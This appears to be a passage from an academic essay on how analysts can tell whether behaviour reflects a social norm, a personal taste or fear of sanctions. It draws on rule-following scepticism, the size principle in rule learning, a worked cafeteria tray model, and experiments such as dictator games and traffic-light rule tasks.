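Simon Blackburn defended the appeal to dispositions by comparing a person doing addition to a glass. A glass on Earth would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though nobody can take it there. In the same way, the person's dispositions might extend to sums too long for her to complete. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would be the same physical object on Alpha Centauri, whereas the person might need a brain the size of the universe to complete the sums. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to beat him now.

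Jared Warren's proposal deals with mistakes by counting only what a person does in the great majority of normal situations, when she isn't drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired. If the diner leaves her tray when she is on the phone but also whenever she is short of sleep, distraction becomes a more plausible explanation than a special rule about phones.

Idealising adds useful data, but the analyst must still assume which situations are normal. If the tray norm has an exception for emergency calls, an analyst who classes all phone calls as interference will miss it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection to Warren. A description of normal situations has to exclude those in which the adder means some other function and miscalculates it, and it is hard to see how it could do that without mentioning what she means.

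### Naturalness

David Lewis accepted the naive answer to the sceptic, that adding really is going on as before. He thought some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that the things that have them are more alike. He considered quaddition less natural than addition because its definition needs an extra "or". In his view, if two interpretations fit a person's behaviour equally well, the more natural one is correct.

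This reply ranks the candidate rules in advance, as a preference for simple explanations does, without adding any data. Boghossian doubts that a single notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Crispin Wright objected to a similar appeal to simplicity, arguing that people know what they mean without working out which hypothesis best explains their past behaviour. His objection matters less here because the analyst is interpreting other people and has to rely on inference.

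A more practical worry is that real social norms are often unnatural by Lewis's standard. A cafeteria may expect everyone to return their trays except on Fridays, when the cleaners come early, and except for people on crutches. A strong preference for natural rules would lead an observer to overlook these exceptions. It seems reasonable to count unnaturalness against a rule that changes in 2031 for no reason, but an exception with an obvious purpose deserves more credence.

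### Correction by the community

Kripke suggested, on Wittgenstein's behalf, looking beyond the individual. We can say that Jones means addition by "plus" if enough of her answers agree with the community's, especially in easy cases, and if her mistakes aren't bizarre. On this view, Smith's answer of 28 is a mistake because other people answer 38.

Other diners' reactions add data that a diner's own conduct could not provide. If they frown when someone leaves his tray while chatting on the phone, but not when someone leaves it to run out to an emergency, then the norm probably has an exception for emergencies and none for chatting.

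The sceptic can reinterpret the corrections too, since a community has corrected only finitely many people. Its members may, for example, disapprove of abandoned trays only until 2030. A whole community can also be wrong about a sum, since 19 + 19 would still be 38 if everybody forgot to carry. But it is much less clear that a group could be wrong about its own table manners if its members know each other's views. Agreement therefore seems a better standard for social norms than for arithmetic.

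The group may not yet have an answer for cases that nobody has faced. George Wilson reads Kripke's argument as showing that what we mean by a word gets settled only over time. Similarly, if the cafeteria starts serving lunch in paper bags, there may be no fact about whether the tray norm covers the bags until people have reacted to a few of them.

### The size principle

People learning a new rule seldom consider alternatives like quus. They choose among a few plausible rules, often after very few examples. The psychological theory of how they do this relies on the *size principle*, which favours the narrowest rule that fits the examples. May (2023) illustrates the principle with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. If a friend picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times without getting more than five, any of the dice could have produced those rolls,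 but the six-sided one is the most likely.

The cafeteria norm might forbid only leaving your own tray on a table, or also walking past a tray somebody else has left. Suppose that in a typical month people leave their own trays 20 times and walk past other people's 80 times. The narrow rule is then broken 20 times and the broad one 100 times. A newcomer hears about a few violations, all of which involve people leaving their own trays.

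If each example is equally likely to be any violation of the actual rule, the probability of n particular examples is (1/20)ⁿ under the narrow rule and (1/100)ⁿ under the broad one. Each example therefore multiplies the odds of the narrow rule by 5. If the newcomer starts with even odds, the narrow rule has a probability of 83% after one example, 96% after two and over 99% after three. She can infer without being told that she may walk past other people's trays, because if that were forbidden, at least one of the examples would probably have involved it.

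*Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) tested the principle on a varied set of data about how people generalise and found broad support for it. These results are evidence about how people learn, but they don't show that the conclusions people reach are correct.

### Rules against acting and rules against allowing

An *act-based* rule, such as the narrow tray rule, forbids people from causing an outcome but not from allowing it. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) used the size principle to explain how people learn such distinctions. In their experiments, participants who saw a single violation in which someone intentionally caused an outcome inferred that the rule was act-based.

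The size principle can explain this result only if either the broad rule covers many more cases than the narrow one or people already lean towards act-based rules. Some theorists think this tendency is part of an innate moral grammar. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest instead that people learn it from the rules they encounter. Most of those rules are act-based, so people form an *overhypothesis*, a general expectation about what rules are like, and apply it to new ones.

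Ayars and Nichols tested this by giving participants some practice rules before the rule of interest:

- Participants who had learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing it than participants who had learned three act-based rules.
- Learning three rules against allowing an outcome had more effect than learning one.
- Participants who had read about laws that punish even accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

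These experiments show that experience can shift the bias, but people could still be born with a bias that experience adjusts. The results suggest that an analyst could support assumptions about a norm with evidence from other norms in the same community. May points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unanswered emails and unwashed dishes, so an analyst who assumed that all norms were act-based would often be wrong.

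### Rules for some people and rules for everyone

The size principle also applies to who is subject to a rule. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults an imaginary island with about 100 inhabitants in two groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. Participants watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers from one group were each described as breaking a rule, then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

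The smaller the group, the more of a coincidence it would be for all four examples to come from it if the rule applied to everyone. If the group makes up a share β of the island and the odds are even beforehand, the examples raise the odds that the rule applies only to that group to (1/β)⁴ to 1. With β = 0.5, the odds are 16 to 1, so a learner should put the chance that the rule applies to everyone at 1 in 17, or about 6%.

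| Group's share of the island | Predicted rate of applying the rule to the other group | Participants' actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

Participants responded to group size in the predicted direction, but they applied the rule to the other group much more often than they should have, according to the calculation. Partington and colleagues conclude that people expect rules to apply to everyone. In a second experiment with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds were sensitive to group size, as adults were. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone, even when all the examples came from a small minority.

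Learners need some expectation of this kind. The narrowest rule that fits the video forbids ribbons only to the four individuals in it. If learners gave every conceivable rule the same initial probability, the size principle would lead them to that rule, and they would never generalise. The principle also can't distinguish between rules that cover equally many cases. Learners can therefore reject quus-like rivals only if they consider them improbable from the start, which requires an assumption much like Lewis's.

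### How the examples were chosen

The calculations also relied on the assumption that the examples were a random sample of the rule's violations, which is often false. Suppose the broad tray rule is in force, but people are 20 times more likely to rebuke someone for leaving a tray than for walking past one. There are then 20 × 20 = 400 rebukes for leaving a tray for every 80 for walking past one, so 83% of rebukes are for leaving trays. Three such rebukes in a row raise the probability of the narrow rule from 50% to only 63%, compared with over 99% under random sampling.

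If the newcomer chooses the cases herself, the size principle doesn't apply. Suppose she asks about three people who left their own trays, and is told each time that the person broke the rule. Both rules predict those answers with certainty, so she learns nothing about which is right.

Teachers choose their examples, and learners can take this into account. In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), participants who had learned prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, while those who had learned permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. Both inferences make sense if the teacher knows the rules and picks the most informative examples. Participants who had learned one prohibition and one permission tended to think other actions were allowed, though less so if an action might be harmful.

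An analyst who only watches the cafeteria has no teacher, because the diners aren't choosing their actions to inform anyone. The people in the island experiment also had the advantage of a video that identified which acts broke the rule.

### Cases where the candidate rules disagree

Two rules that give the same result in every case so far may give different results in the next, so the most useful observations are of cases where the candidate rules differ. Partington and colleagues needed such cases to find out which rule their participants had learned. Four Hibbles with ribbons might be breaking a rule against ribbons, a rule against Hibbles wearing ribbons, or even a rule about Hibbles that has nothing to do with ribbons. They therefore also asked about a Hibble without a ribbon, Glerks with and without one, and a visitor with a ribbon who belonged to neither group.

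The three tray rules from the start of this section differ in a similar way.

| Situation | "Return your own tray" | "Keep the tables clear" | "Return your own tray when it's busy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your own tray, busy lunch | Return it | Return it | Return it |
| A stranger's tray, busy lunch | No requirement | Return it | No requirement |
| Your own tray, quiet afternoon | Return it | Return it | No requirement |

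In the cafeteria model, diners return a tray 73% of the time when the norm requires it and 27% of the time when it doesn't. Observing a thousand busy lunches would not change the odds between "return your own tray" and "return your own tray when it's busy", because both rules predict the same rate then. Observing one tray returned on a quiet afternoon would multiply the odds of the first rule by 2.7, and observing five would multiply them by about 148.

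The new case must differ from the old ones only in the relevant way. A quiet afternoon also has fewer onlookers, so a diner who leaves her tray then may be breaking a rule she follows when more people can see her. If the few people present frown at her, the rule probably applies in the afternoon too.

Such tests can distinguish only between rules that the analyst has thought of, and only if a case where those rules require different behaviour can occur. The analyst can't test the rule that changes at the end of 2030 by observing lunches before 2031. Until then, the analyst can reject that rule only by assuming that norms don't change without a reason.

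## The experimental variation that separates norms from preferences and beliefs

Experimenters can change people's circumstances, which most of the analysts in earlier sections could not. To separate a taste, a norm and a fear of fines, they need changes that affect only one of these causes. Random assignment helps, because people in different conditions then start with the same tastes and beliefs on average. But it doesn't guarantee that a change affects behaviour only through the intended cause. Experimenters have to defend that assumption separately. It is an exclusion restriction, like the assumption that rainfall affects the supply of a crop but not the demand for it.

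### Treatments in the cafeteria

In the cafeteria model, the log-odds of returning a tray are t − c + kq + pF, and the taste, norm and fine populations all start at a 73% return rate. If management moves the rack further away, which raises c, the effort of the walk, from 1 to 2, the log-odds fall from 1 to 0 in every population and all three return rates drop to 50%. The drop is large, but we can't tell from it why people had been returning their trays.

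Now suppose a notice reports a survey in which only 40% of diners thought people should return their trays. If the diners believe it, q falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The norm-followers' log-odds fall to 2.5 × 0.4 − 1 = 0, so they return 50% of their trays, while the other two populations do not change their behaviour. If the notice instead says that there will be no fines, p falls to zero. Only the fearful diners respond, and their rate falls to 27%.

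| Change | Taste | Norm | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| The walk costs twice as much | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| q falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| Fines ruled out | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| q falls to 0.4 and p falls to 0.1 | 73% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, diners infer from the survey that the management, too, has lost interest in trays, so they halve their estimate of the chance of a fine. The fearful diners now respond exactly as the norm-followers do. An analyst who assumed that the notice affected only q would report a norm in a cafeteria where nobody cares what the others think. The promise about fines could also change more than one belief, if diners concluded from it that nobody minds about the trays.

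In general, a notice changes the log-odds of returning a tray by Δt − Δc + kΔq + FΔp, where Δ stands for a change and F, the size of the fine, stays fixed. The analyst can work out k only if Δt, Δc and Δp are all zero and Δq is known and nonzero. Diners who don't believe the survey will keep returning their trays, and will look as if they have a taste for tidiness.

A leak is less of a problem if the analyst knows its size and can compare two messages that leak in different proportions. Suppose one notice lowers q by 0.4 and p by 0.1, and another lowers q by 0.2 and p by 0.1. The first lowers the log-odds by 0.4k + 0.1F and the second by 0.2k + 0.1F, so their effects differ by 0.2k. Fearful diners fall to 50% after either notice, but norm-followers fall to 50% after the first and only to 62% after the second.

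Tastes are harder to change than beliefs. Having staff clear each table as soon as a diner gets up would remove a tidy diner's reason to return her tray, but it would also suggest that trays are the staff's job. Experimenters therefore often attribute to taste whatever behaviour remains after they have removed the other causes, including behaviour due to causes they have overlooked.

An average response doesn't show how many people follow the norm, either. If half the diners were norm-followers and half had the taste, the survey would lower the overall rate to about 62%. It would do the same if every diner had both motives, with t at about 0.95 and k at about 1.3. Distinguishing these cases requires several observations of each diner.

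### News of what others do and what they approve of

The most direct way to test for a norm is to change people's expectations of each other. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the Right Thing*, did this in the dictator game, where fear of rejection can't explain the results. Some dictators were told what most people in an earlier session had done, and others what most people had said one ought to do. In each case, the information favoured generosity for one group and selfishness for another. Further groups received both kinds of information, which sometimes conflicted.

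According to Bicchieri and Sontuoso, both kinds of news affected dictators' expectations and choices when the two didn't conflict. A fixed taste for sharing doesn't easily explain this, since random assignment should have spread that taste evenly across the groups. When one kind of news pointed towards generosity and the other towards selfishness, only the news about conduct affected what dictators gave.

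That result fits Bicchieri's definition, on which people prefer to follow a norm only if they expect others to follow it. A dictator who learns that most people keep the money has a reason to keep it too, even if most people think she should share. But someone who merely copies others would also keep it. The two explanations predict different behaviour in the opposite case, where most people share but few think they ought to. A copier would share, while a norm-follower in Bicchieri's sense would have no normative expectation to meet. If information about what others did was also decisive in that case, the dictators look more like copiers.

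News about approval is therefore better evidence of a norm than news about conduct, provided that it doesn't also change beliefs about conduct. Bicchieri and Dimant (2019) report in *Nudging with Care* that people who hear that most others don't lie usually infer that most others disapprove of lying, but are less ready to infer honesty from news of disapproval, because people often don't do what they say. So a message about approval mainly changes expectations about approval, while a message about conduct tends to change expectations about both.

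A message about what people approve of can also lower expectations about what they do. Bicchieri and Dimant point out that telling teachers they should turn up for work may suggest that many of them don't. They think it would be more effective in India, where 25% of teachers were absent on a given day, to say that most teachers do attend. An experimenter who told teachers they should turn up and found no effect might wrongly conclude that teachers don't care about approval, when the message had strengthened their belief that others approve of attendance but weakened their belief that other teachers attend, and the two effects had cancelled out.

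Both kinds of news can also change beliefs about facts. Suppose the diner returns her tray only to spare the cleaners some work. If she hears that most diners see no need to return trays, she may conclude that the cleaners don't mind, and stop. She would then be responding to the survey as a norm-follower would, even though her preference is unconditional.

### Convenient beliefs

An experiment by Bicchieri, Dimant and Silvia Sonderegger suggests that people sometimes choose what to believe, whereas the cafeteria treatments relied on diners simply believing what they read. Participants had to say which of two statements about earlier participants was true, for instance that most had lied or that most had not. They then rolled a die in private and reported the result, which gave them an opportunity to lie. Among those who knew in advance that they would have this opportunity, 62.8% thought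 that most earlier participants had lied, compared with 47.2% of those who didn't know.

Experimenters give people news to change their beliefs and see whether their conduct follows, but here what participants wanted to do changed their beliefs. They distorted their beliefs about what others had done but not about what others approved of, which is another reason to prefer news about approval.

People can also accept a message but decide that it is about somebody else. Bicchieri and Dimant describe a trust game in which an investor sends money to a trustee, the amount triples, and the trustee decides how much to return. Some trustees heard that most earlier trustees had returned at least half. When returning half was expensive, this message backfired if there was also a weak punishment for returning less. Bicchieri and Dimant attribute this to trustees who had received a lot telling themselves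 that the majority had received less and so could afford to be honest. These trustees may have believed the message, but it didn't change what they expected of people in their own position.

Social information can even change what looks like a stable taste. In *The Measurement of Changes in Distributional Preferences* (Cui, Dai and Alevy, 2025), participants who were told about the largest amounts that others had given gave significantly more than a control group, especially when giving was cheap. Generosity measured after such a message therefore partly reflects the message, not just the participants' preferences.

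### A costly rule that benefits nobody

Sharing money is an awkward test of norms because people may like the other player to have some. *Norms Make Preferences Social* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2015) avoided this problem by using a rule that helps no one. Participants steered a stick figure across a screen past five red traffic lights, each of which turned green five seconds after the figure reached it. They started with eight euros and lost eight cents for every second they took. The rule in the instructions was to wait for green, which cost two euros over the five lights, but participants could walk on at any time without a penalty.

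A selfish person would ignore the lights, and so would someone who cared only about how money is divided, because waiting didn't affect anyone else's payment. Yet 62.5% of participants waited at every light, compared with 12.5% in a group whose instructions described when the lights would change but didn't call anything a rule. Habits learned at real traffic lights therefore explain only a small part of the obedience.

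Kimbrough and Vostroknutov use waiting time to measure how strongly each person cares about norms. In their model, a participant who saves x euros by not waiting has a utility of x − φg(x/2), where φ is her sensitivity to norms and g is the disutility of breaking one, which rises at an increasing rate the more she breaks it. People with a higher φ wait longer, but waiting time measures φ only if g is the same for everyone. If one participant finds small violations worse than another does, her waiting time reflects both g and φ, and Kimbrough and Vostroknutov acknowledge that the task can't separate them.

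The experimenters also checked that the traffic-light task wasn't measuring kindness. After the task, participants played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, where contributing money helps the group but costs the contributor. The experimenters grouped participants by how long they had waited at the lights, without telling them. The groups of rule-followers, who had waited longest, and the groups of rule-breakers both began by contributing 58% of their money. By the last round, the rule-followers contributed 64% and the rule-breakers 29%.

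In mixed groups, there was no significant relationship between waiting and contributing. If rule-followers were simply kinder, they should have contributed more in these groups too. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov conclude that rule-followers obey a norm of contributing as long as others do. There is some evidence that rule-followers responded more to other people's contributions, but it is only marginally significant (p = 0.078).

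### Varying expectations about the rule

The traffic lights rule out some rival explanations, but don't show whether people obey because of what they expect of others. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports a series of experiments on this question with 14,034 participants, most of them recruited online in the United States. Its version of the task had a single light that took 12 seconds to change, and participants gave up about half of their possible earnings by waiting.

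Overall, 66% of participants obeyed the rule. Of those who first had to answer questions about how to earn the most, 58% obeyed, compared with 70% of the rest, some of whom may have waited because they weren't paying attention. In a version without traffic lights, where the rule was to stay in a grey area until a cross disappeared, 60% obeyed.

The rule was arbitrary, but people had expectations about it straight away. The median observer guessed that 60% of participants would obey, and nearly 80% of observers thought that most people would consider obeying very appropriate. The experiment therefore removes fines and concern for other people's payments as reasons to obey, but not social expectations. A participant alone at her computer may still think about what others would say.

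To vary these expectations, Gächter and colleagues asked other participants what they would do in each of five cases. For one group, the cases differed in the share of people who disapproved of breaking the rule, and for a separate group, in the share who obeyed it.

| | Varying how many disapprove of violations | Varying how many obey |
|---|---|---|
| Obey when the share is 0–20% | 35% | 29% |
| Obey when the share is 81–100% | 56% | 56% |
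| Always obey | 19% | 20% |
| Never obey | 29% | 34% |
| Obey only above some threshold | 30% | 31% |
| Other patterns | 22% | 15% |

On the cafeteria model's log-odds scale, the rise from 35% to 56% is about 0.85. If we take the lowest and highest shares to be 10% and 90%, k is about 1.1, less than half its value in the norm population. This k is only an average, though, because about half of the participants gave the same answer at every level.

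The design has two weaknesses. First, someone who reads that 90% of people disapprove of violations may assume that most people also obey, so the effect in the first column could include some of the effect in the second. Second, asking five questions that differ in only one number gives participants a strong hint that the number should matter. The participants whose answers went up and down irregularly may not have been weighing expectations at all.

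With a later replication included, Gächter and colleagues find that 22% of participants obey regardless of how many people disapprove of violations, and 23% obey regardless of how many others do. They treat these figures as a lower bound on intrinsic respect for rules. But different people answered the two sets of questions, and someone who obeys regardless of how many others obey may still care whether others disapprove. The share who would obey regardless of both could be anything from zero to 22%.

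### Seeing others break the rule

Gächter and colleagues also showed participants recordings of one to six earlier participants crossing the screen, chosen so that all, some or none of them obeyed. With nobody to watch, 77% of participants obeyed on their second attempt. Watching others obey made no significant difference, but only 55% obeyed when they watched six others all jump the light. One rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered obedience by about eight percentage points. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, also found that seeing violations led to further violations.

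This is better evidence than a hypothetical question, because participants made real choices after seeing real conduct. It also avoids the reflection problem, since the people in the recordings couldn't respond to the participant. But it doesn't isolate the empirical expectation. In a separate test with 490 people, those who had seen others break the rule considered violations less inappropriate than those who hadn't, though their view of obeying didn't change. Seeing someone jump the light also draws attention to the money saved by doing so, though participants who had answered the questions about earnings should have known this already.

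### Adding harm and punishment

In the last set of experiments, Gächter and colleagues added motives to the traffic-light task one at a time. First, breaking the rule cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. Next, rule-breakers also had a 10% chance of losing their earnings from the task, which still left breaking the rule more profitable on average. Finally, that chance rose to 90%, which made breaking the rule unprofitable. The last column gives the average share of people who obeyed at every level of the expectation they were asked about.

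| Treatment | Obey | Obey whatever the expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 55% | 27% |
| Breaking it also cancels a donation | 61% | 39% |
| And carries a 10% chance of punishment | 62% | 41% |
| And carries a 90% chance of punishment | 78% | 57% |

The donation isolates concern for others fairly well, because participants keep the same money either way. It could still affect other motives, since a rule that protects a charity may seem more legitimate and lead people to expect more disapproval if they break it. The last column also shows that "unconditional" rule-followers aren't necessarily acting out of respect for the rule. The share of people who ignore expectations more than doubles as the other motives accumulate, presumably because a donation or a likely punishment is reason enough for them to follow the rule.

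Gächter and colleagues note that the strong punishment raised obedience by 16 points, less than the 20 to 25 points they get by varying expectations. That comparison is less informative than it looks. Before the strong punishment, 62% already obeyed, so it could change the behaviour of only the other 38%, and it changed about two fifths of them. The effect of expectations comes from comparing almost no support with almost complete support. Comparing 50% with 70% would probably have shown a much smaller effect. We can rank causes by their effects only if we know how much the experiments varied each one.

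### Hiding the choice

If a sanction depends on others seeing what a person does, it should stop working when nobody can see. James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim (2009) tested a version of this idea in a dictator game where a computer sometimes overrode the dictator and imposed a low payment. The recipient saw the amount but not whether the dictator or the computer had chosen it. When the computer intervened more often, more dictators chose the low payment themselves, since the recipient could less easily blame them for it.

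In one treatment run by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007), dictators chose between six dollars and five for themselves without knowing whether taking six would leave the recipient with one dollar or five. They could find out for free. A dictator who cares only about the final payments, and who would give up a dollar to stop the recipient losing four, should find out. Many dictators took the six dollars without doing so, which suggests that some people share in the ordinary game because they can't avoid knowing how a selfish choice would affect the recipient.

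*From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, by Capraro, Halpern and Perc, describes an even simpler way to opt out. In a 2006 experiment by Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes, some dictators paid a dollar to avoid the game. They ended up with less money than if they had played and kept everything, and the recipient got nothing in either case. If dictators value their own money, preferences over the two players' payments alone cannot explain this.

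These experiments show that people care about something besides payments, but hiding a choice doesn't fully separate norms from tastes. A diner who respects what her colleagues think she ought to do may return her tray even in an empty room. Another may follow the same norm only because she dislikes being glared at, and a third may follow no norm but want to appear generous. If secrecy changes nothing, the first diner looks like someone with an unconditional taste for returning trays. If secrecy lowers the return rate, the analyst still can't tell the second diner from the third.

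Bicchieri and Alex Chavez varied both what people could see and what they could expect. According to Bicchieri and Sontuoso, proposers in an ultimatum game could divide ten dollars equally, keep eight, or let a coin decide between the two. Most players expected others to consider both the equal split and the coin fair. The experimenters then changed what responders knew:

- When responders knew about the coin and could see whether the proposer had used it, proposers chose it most often.
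- When responders didn't know that the coin was available, proposers chose the equal split much more often than the coin.
- When responders knew about the coin but couldn't tell whether the proposer had used it, the most common choice was to keep eight dollars.

Proposers with a fixed taste for fair procedures would have used the coin the same way in every condition. Bicchieri and Sontuoso see the changes as evidence of a norm that some proposers evade when they can. But responders could reject offers, and a proposer who only feared rejection might behave the same way. A responder may refuse an offer of two dollars as greedy if he has never heard of the coin, but accept it if he can't rule out that the coin chose it. Repeating the three conditions in a dictator game would remove this explanation.

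### An option to take money

The economist John List (2007) changed the dictator game by letting the dictator take money as well as give it. As Capraro and colleagues describe it, the dictator started with ten dollars and the recipient with five. In the ordinary version, the dictator could give up to five dollars. About 70% gave something, and many gave $2.50, which left both players with $7.50. When dictators could also take a dollar from the recipient, only 20% did so, but the cluster at $2.50 disappeared and giving nothing became the most common choice. Nicholas Bardsley (2008) found a similar result.

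Suppose a dictator ranks outcomes only by the final payments. If she gives $2.50 in the ordinary version, she prefers $7.50 each to $10 for herself and $5 for the recipient. Both outcomes are still available when she can also take a dollar from the recipient, so although she might now prefer to take it, she shouldn't switch from giving $2.50 to giving nothing.

Adding random mistakes to this explanation doesn't make it fit the results. Under the softmax rule, an extra option reduces the probability of every other option by the same proportion, so the ratio of people giving $2.50 to people giving nothing should stay the same. If anything, giving nothing should become relatively less popular, since the people most likely to take a dollar are those who would otherwise have given nothing.

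A norm can explain the change. In the ordinary version, giving nothing is the meanest thing a dictator can do. When the dictator can also take, giving nothing may seem like a respectable compromise. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber found that people's ratings of how appropriate each choice is in such games help predict what dictators do. The next section discusses their method.

But List's experiment rules out only tastes that depend on payments alone. A dictator may dislike choosing the meanest option, whatever anyone else does or thinks, and this unconditional taste would have the same effect. She may also want to look less selfish than the available choices allow. Bardsley suggested that giving in dictator games may be partly an artefact of the experiment, because participants look at the options and guess what they are supposed to do.

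Experimenters can also change the wording without changing the options. Capraro and colleagues report that responders in the ultimatum game turn down more offers when the choice is called "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it is called "reducing the proposer's payoff". In another game, people choose an equal division more often when it is labelled "more fair". Preferences over payments can't explain these effects, but participants may be taking the labels as a sign of what the experimenter thinks is right. Such effects also vary between experiments. Some found that dictators were more generous when the money started with the recipient and the dictator had to take it, but at least four others failed to replicate this.

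### Experimenter demand

Participants who try to do what the experimenter seems to want can make it look as if there is a norm in almost any of these studies. The problem is most obvious in the traffic-light task, where the experimenter announces the rule. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept that obedience in their task could be purely a demand effect, but they argue that this is no objection, because people wouldn't care about the experimenter's wishes unless they were sensitive to norms. Gächter and colleagues argue similarly that all rules demand something of people.

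This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to measure a general willingness to obey, but a weaker one if the aim is to learn why people follow a norm among themselves. A diner may defer to a researcher in a laboratory and ignore what her colleagues think about trays, or the other way round. In the cafeteria model's terms, the experimenter's wishes are a further cause that belongs to neither q nor p.

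Anonymity offers only limited reassurance that participants weren't trying to please the experimenters. In a university laboratory, where the experimenters knew who the participants were, 60% waited at the light. Online, where they didn't, 58% of those who had answered the same questions waited. Being identifiable to the researcher seems to make little difference, but the students may have differed from the online participants in other ways, and people can want to please an experimenter even when they are anonymous.

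Telling participants what other people think raises the same suspicion, because a researcher who announces that most people approve of sharing appears to be recommending it. One possible control is to tell some participants the same thing about a group they don't care about. The apparent recommendation would be the same, so any difference in behaviour would have to come from whose expectations the participants were told about. The experimenter would need to know which groups matter to the participants.

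### Norms that have become tastes

All the tests that change expectations rely on a change in behaviour, so they will miss people who once followed a norm because of what others expected and now follow it for its own sake. Suppose the diners in the norm population have returned their trays for so many years that k has fallen to zero and t has risen to 2. They still return 73% of their trays. If they learn that hardly anyone supports the rule any more, they return just as many, and the test classifies them as people who like returning trays.

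This classification is correct on Bicchieri's definition. Bicchieri and Dimant distinguish social norms from moral rules, which people follow because they think them right, whatever others do or think. For Brennan and his co-authors, the cafeteria may still have a norm if the diners still disapprove of abandoned trays and know that the others do too. The test determines whether behaviour now depends on expectations, but not where the behaviour came from.

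The distinction matters for policy. Bicchieri and Dimant give the example of child marriage. Parents may marry a daughter early because they think it is morally right, because they are following a social norm, or because they believe that an unmarried girl is at greater risk of rape or an unwanted pregnancy. News that other families have begun to wait would influence only the parents who follow a norm. The same practice can also have different causes within one community. Many Muslim women wear a veil as a valued sign of their faith, while others in strict countries wear it only to avoid severe punishment.

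Comparing newcomers with long-serving staff might show where a taste came from. Suppose the cafeteria's norm has collapsed, and people hired since then return 27% of their trays while long-serving staff still return 73%. The long-serving staff probably acquired their taste from the norm. This inference assumes that the firm still hires the same kind of people and that age alone doesn't make people tidier.

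In the traffic-light study, no participant could have internalised the rule about a grey area and a cross, because nobody had seen it before. But the people who obeyed regardless of what others did may have internalised something more general, such as a habit of following rules. Gächter and colleagues found that people prone to shame were more likely to obey. The researchers expect unconditional obedience to matter more outside the laboratory, where rules have a meaning and people have moral feelings about them.

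### From the laboratory to the cafeteria

Rates of obedience to arbitrary rules are similar across laboratories. Gächter and colleagues cite replications in which 58% of American and 55% of Swedish participants obeyed. They also cite a study in five countries in which 56% of people followed a rule to put balls into the less profitable of two buckets. When the same people did the bucket task twice, a month apart, 61% and 62% obeyed.

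That stability shows that the tasks measure something real, but not that it predicts how people follow norms elsewhere. Even within the laboratory, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found a correlation of only 0.19 between how long people waited at the lights and how much they gave in the dictator game. The people who waited longest gave nearly twice as much as those who waited least, but each group had only seven people.

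The rules also differ from most social norms because an experimenter states them clearly, whereas many norms are vague and emerge from how people treat each other. Gächter and colleagues add that their tasks require patience, and that participants who watched others did so for only one round, whereas people in daily life can watch each other repeatedly. If violations make further violations seem more acceptable, a norm that holds for one round in a laboratory might break down over time outside it.

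Field experiments avoid some of these problems. Bicchieri and Dimant describe a 2007 study by Wesley Schultz and colleagues, who told households how their electricity use compared with their neighbours'. Heavy users cut back, but light users began to use more. When the message added a smiling face for light users and a frowning one for heavy users, heavy users still cut back, but light users did not change their use. Both messages gave the same information about neighbours' use, so the difference in light users' responses is evidence that approval has an effect of its own.

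In the field, though, it is harder to be sure what else a message changes. A heavy user may learn from the comparison that she is wasting money, and cut back out of self-interest. The smiling face may persuade a light user that the electricity company knows best. Experimenters may also choose the wrong group for comparison. Bicchieri and her colleagues were surprised to find, in their work on sanitation in India, that families and close friends influenced people's decisions but neighbours did not. A message about the neighbours would have had little effect there, and an analyst could have mistaken a norm among relatives for a private taste. (A field experiment in Saudi Arabia, described in the next section, corrected people's beliefs about what others in their own community thought.)

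### Predictions and assumptions

The table shows how each manipulation should affect someone with only one of the three motives. "Taste" here means a preference for certain outcomes, such as a tidy room or a fair division of money.

| Manipulation | Taste | Norm | Fear of sanctions | Assumption required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News that fewer people approve of the rule | No change | Compliance falls | No change | The news changes no beliefs about sanctions or other facts, and people apply it to their own group |
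| News that fewer people follow the rule | No change | Compliance falls | No change | As above, and people aren't simply copying each other |
| A costly rule that benefits nobody and has no penalty | People break it | People follow it if they expect others to follow and approve of it | People break it | People aren't confused, acting from habit or trying to please the experimenter |
| Hiding the choice | No change | No change if people respect the rule itself, but compliance falls if they fear disapproval | Compliance falls | People believe that nobody can see, and don't take secrecy as permission |
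| Adding an option to take money | Giving nothing doesn't become more common | Giving nothing may become more common | No change if nobody can punish | The new option doesn't hint at what the experimenter wants, and people don't simply dislike choosing the meanest option |
| Raising the penalty | No change | No change | Compliance rises | The penalty doesn't change beliefs about what others do or approve of |

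## What reports of expectations and judgments add to behaviour

In several experiments in the previous section, researchers told people what others did or approved of, then observed how they behaved. To work out k, an analyst also has to know how much this information changed people's normative expectations. The obvious way to find out is to ask them. Researchers have two main methods of doing so. Both avoid assumptions about what people expect, but require assumptions about how they answer.

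### What asking can settle

*Measuring Social Norms in Economics* (Görges and Nosenzo, 2020) gives the example of women's employment in Germany. Shortly before reunification, more than 90% of East German women were in the labour force, compared with less than 60% in the West, and East German mothers still work more today. People often attribute this to more egalitarian gender norms in the East, but a woman may also work less because employers pay her less or because she values time with her child more. Public childcare is also easier to find in the East, and employers there may discriminate less. Records of who works can't distinguish between these explanations.

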